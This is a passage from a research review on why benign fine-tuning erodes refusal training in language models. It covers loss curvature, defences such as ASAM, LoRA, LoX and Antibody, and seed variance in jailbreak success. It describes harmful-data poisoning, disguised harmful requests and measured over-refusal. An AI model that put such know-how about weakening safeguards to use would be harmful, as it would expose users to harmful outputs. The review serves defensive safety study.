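Max Springer and colleagues first checked whether a few directions dominate the curvature. They calculated gradients on 100 safe answers in two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that the curvature fell steeply after the first few directions. This is only weak support for the first condition, because if each answer contributes one gradient, 100 answers can reveal at most 100 curved directions, however many the model has.

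They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the actual change in the weights. A language model rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the overlap score mostly separated the datasets that did great damage from those that did little. One exception was a set of 100 instruction examples, which damaged refusals badly but had an overlap score close to those of harmless datasets.

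The score did not work as well for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The LoRA results also weaken the claim that fine-tuning always harms safety. The Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school mathematics. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same datasets raised its score to 1.77 and 1.38, respectively.

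The paper's central prediction remains untested. Max Springer and colleagues did not check whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time, and they did not measure curvature coupling, which they say requires too much computation. The overlap score is calculated from the finished weight change, so developers can use it to predict the result of a safety test only after training.

### Flattening and re-sharpening

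Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety training makes the refusal loss flatter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, on another 10,000 examples of refusals. The largest curvature of the refusal loss fell about 100-fold in most layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary instruction examples. The loss became flatter still in the middle layers, but its largest curvature for one group of weights in the last layer rose 11.2-fold. In a similar experiment with science questions instead of refusals, that curvature rose only 1.2-fold.

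Part of the flattening may come from how Guo and colleagues measured it. They estimated curvature from the squared gradients of refusal answers, and these gradients shrink as a model becomes more likely to refuse. In a one-weight model that either refuses or complies, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusal. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the squared gradient 100-fold, while the true curvature, which is proportional to p(1 − p), falls only about fivefold.

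For the same reason, a model will look sharper once it becomes less sure of refusing, so some of the re-sharpening may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. But this wouldn't easily explain why the last layer became sharper while the middle layers became flatter.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Max Springer and colleagues' first condition is mainly about how few directions hold most of the curvature, while the 100-fold fall is in the curvature's size. Guo and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate. Before the extra refusal training, the sharpest direction accounted for 49 per cent of the measured curvature for refusals and 27 per cent for science questions. The re-sharpening is a harder problem for the theory, which allows the curvature to change only slightly during training.

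The extra flatness did not preserve the model's refusals. Before the benign fine-tuning, the model with 10,000 extra refusals answered none of the harmful requests, and afterwards it answered 59.6 per cent. The original chat model went from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the extra refusals gave no lasting protection. After fine-tuning, the model with them answered 67.5 per cent of harmful requests, and the original answered 63.6 per cent. If a flat refusal loss just before fine-tuning protects so little, flatness on ordinary text before safety training is unlikely to protect much either.

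The fine-tuning also damaged other skills. The safety-trained Llama model's score on a general-knowledge exam fell from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent, though Guo and colleagues describe the damage as mild.

Refusals were easy to restore. After ten safety examples, the model again answered no harmful requests, and starting each answer with a refusal phrase cut the share it answered from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. Inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew more. Benign fine-tuning had evidently left intact much of what the model learned in safety training. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a model relearns refusal faster than it first learned it.

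Other studies differ on how much the geometry changes. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B changed the loss surface for harmful content by only 1.46 per cent, compared with 20.37 per cent for general data. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which tracked the model's internal signals, reports a larger change. The similarity between the fine-tuned and original refusal signals fell from 0.91 to 0.63 during training, where 1 is a perfect match. A plot of the loss along two directions can easily miss a change in the few directions that matter.

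The direction in which a model's weights move also affects how far they can move before the model becomes unsafe. *AsFT* (2025) describes a safe region that is wide along the direction in which safety training moved the weights and narrow along harmful directions. This fits the earlier evidence on basins, where random weight changes did far less damage than training on harmful data.

### Defences that look for flat regions

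Some researchers have tried to keep models refusing harmful requests after later fine-tuning by changing the shape of the loss landscape after pretraining. These defences show whether flatness can help when developers use it specifically to preserve safety training.

During the benign fine-tuning itself, Guo and colleagues tried adaptive SAM (ASAM), a version of sharpness-aware minimization that accounts for the size of each weight. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that models trained on 10,000 extra refusals answered after fine-tuning on 100 or 5,000 benign examples.

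| Fine-tuning method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 59.6 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 57.6 |
| All weights, with ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 24.5 | 34.2 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

ASAM helped in every column, but LoRA, which limits how the weights can change, helped much more. Guo and colleagues conclude that both methods protect less as the amount of data grows. ASAM's benefit clearly shrank in Qwen, but in Llama it was about 18 points with either amount of data. The ASAM runs used half the batch size of the ordinary runs, so sharpness was not the only difference.

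Before the later fine-tuning, *LoX* (2025) moves the model's weights further in the direction safety training had already moved them. This took a Llama-2-7B model from a narrow safe region to a wider, flatter one, and the same benign fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe. The new weights were also further from the edge of the safe region, which could protect the model even if the region were no flatter.

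*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) applies the idea behind SAM during preference learning, but only in directions that matter for safety. This is meant to make refusals robust without limiting the model's other abilities. Sharpness-aware pretraining can't be this selective, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against harmful examples hidden in customers' training data. The defence adds a term to safety training that favours weights where the loss on harmful answers is flat. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B on school mathematics mixed with some harmful examples. With ordinary safety training, 23.9 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful afterwards. Adding only the flatness term cut this to 13.0 per cent, while accuracy on the mathematics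 rose from 10.9 to 16.0 per cent. The complete method, which also gives suspicious examples less weight and adds another refusal term, cut the share of harmful answers to 1.2 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues use "flat" in a different sense from sharpness-aware pretraining, so their result is not evidence that flatter base models would be safer. They measure how far the harmful loss can fall within a small distance ρ of the current weights. On a slope, this is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so they mainly reduce steepness rather than curvature. A harmful example then has little effect on the weights at first. Sharpness-aware pretraining lowers the curvature of the loss on ordinary text, and may leave the slope towards harmful answers as steep as before.

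The defence also depends on the developer running the later fine-tuning, so it doesn't stop attackers who have their own copy of the weights. It was less effective at high learning rates.

### The settings of the later fine-tuning

Developers can also protect refusals by choosing better training settings, without any special defence. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. With standard settings, the model gave unsafe answers to 16.0 per cent of harmful requests. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of batches per update cut this to 4.6 per cent, and the model's instruction-following score rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On the Alpaca dataset, better settings cut unsafe answers from 18.5 to 8.1 per cent, but the instruction-following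 score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

Lower learning rates and larger batches kept models safer. So did combining the gradients of several batches before each update, which has the same effect as a larger batch. During later fine-tuning, then, less gradient noise went with more durable refusals. But larger batches mean fewer updates for the same data. Although Kim and colleagues trained for more passes to make up for slower learning, they did not test noise separately from the number of steps or how far the weights moved. Models whose weights moved further generally gave more unsafe answers.

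They also tested weight averaging, which replaces the latest weights with a running average. The table compares the three approaches after training on Dolly. Disguised requests hide a harmful aim, for example in a story. The last column gives the score on harmless requests that look similar.

| Fine-tuning | Unsafe answers to plain requests (%) | Unsafe answers to disguised requests (%) | Score on harmless requests (%) |
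|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| Best settings found | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 |
| Weight averaging | 2.5 | 37.3 | 80.0 |

Better settings helped much less with disguised requests, and the lower score on harmless requests suggests that some of the gain came from refusing too often. Weight averaging did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that it works by keeping some of the original weights in the average. This explanation seems incomplete, because their formula gives the previous average a weight of only 0.25 in their best run, which would leave less than 0.1 per cent of the original after five updates.

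Kim and colleagues argue that refusal is more fragile than general ability. In their plots, the loss surface is narrower and steeper for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level where the model could still follow instructions fairly well. Chen and colleagues found no such gap in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, so this fragility may depend on the model or on how researchers score it.

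These results make base models harder to compare. Better fine-tuning settings reduced unsafe answers on Dolly by 11.3 points, more than the 6.6 points Shang and colleagues gained by having a model imitate one with safety pretraining. Yano and colleagues found that suitable fine-tuning learning rates also vary widely between base models.

Researchers can compare base models more fairly by fine-tuning each one at many settings and counting unsafe answers in runs that learned the new task equally well. This would be a safety version of the learning-forgetting tradeoff. If they use one learning rate for every model, they may only find out which model that rate suits. Choosing each model's best rate by its score on the new task has a different problem, because a difference in safety may then come from the chosen rates.

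### When near-identical runs disagree

Safety scores vary between fine-tuning runs even when the base model, data and settings are the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, with five random seeds per combination. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73 per cent with one seed and 82 per cent with another.

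Some of this variation comes from the test itself, because a model that samples its answers can answer the same request differently each time. Fraser and colleagues ran the test five times on single models and found that the scores usually varied more after fine-tuning than before. With 440 requests and a rate near 78 per cent, sampling alone would typically spread five scores over at most about 5 points. The 9-point gap is larger, but it is also the most extreme of many comparisons, so the smaller gap that Cao and colleagues typically found between seeds is a better guide to what to expect.

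Pretraining also adds variation. No one seems to have compared refusals across the PolyPythias seeds, but Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did so for another family of models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different selections of text, with three pretraining seeds for each selection. They ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds, then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests.

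The choice of text accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in this failure rate, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent. These shares are uncertain, and the range for the pretraining run is 16 to 59 per cent. Still, chance in pretraining seems to matter at least as much as chance in safety training. When Chang and colleagues ranked two selections of text using one model from each, the order differed from that of the six-model averages 23.4 per cent of the time.

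They also repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The requests that got past the repeats correlated at 0.84 with those that got past the original, not much higher than the 0.81 for a run with a new seed. Two rounds of safety training on one base model correlated at 0.985. Sharing only the order of data, which decides which examples end up in a batch together, had no detectable effect. Even the two repeats, which ran on the same hardware and software, correlated at only 0.85 with each other. Tiny random variations in the processors' calculations were apparently enough to make the runs diverge.

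This makes it hard to trace a model's refusals back to particular gradient errors in pretraining. It doesn't show whether the typical size of those errors matters, because all runs of a given model size used the same batch size.

The figures show how much repetition a test of pretraining noise would need. A single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of the average for its selection of text. If the variance shares above apply, the pretraining run contributes about 2.7 points and the safety-training seed about 2.1, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. Repeating the safety training on one base model reduces only the seed's contribution. Even after many repeats, comparing one base model from each of two batch sizes would leave a standard error of nearly 4 points in the difference.

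Researchers would need about eight or nine pretraining runs at each batch size, with one round of safety training per run, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. They would then have to test each model across the full range of later fine-tuning settings.
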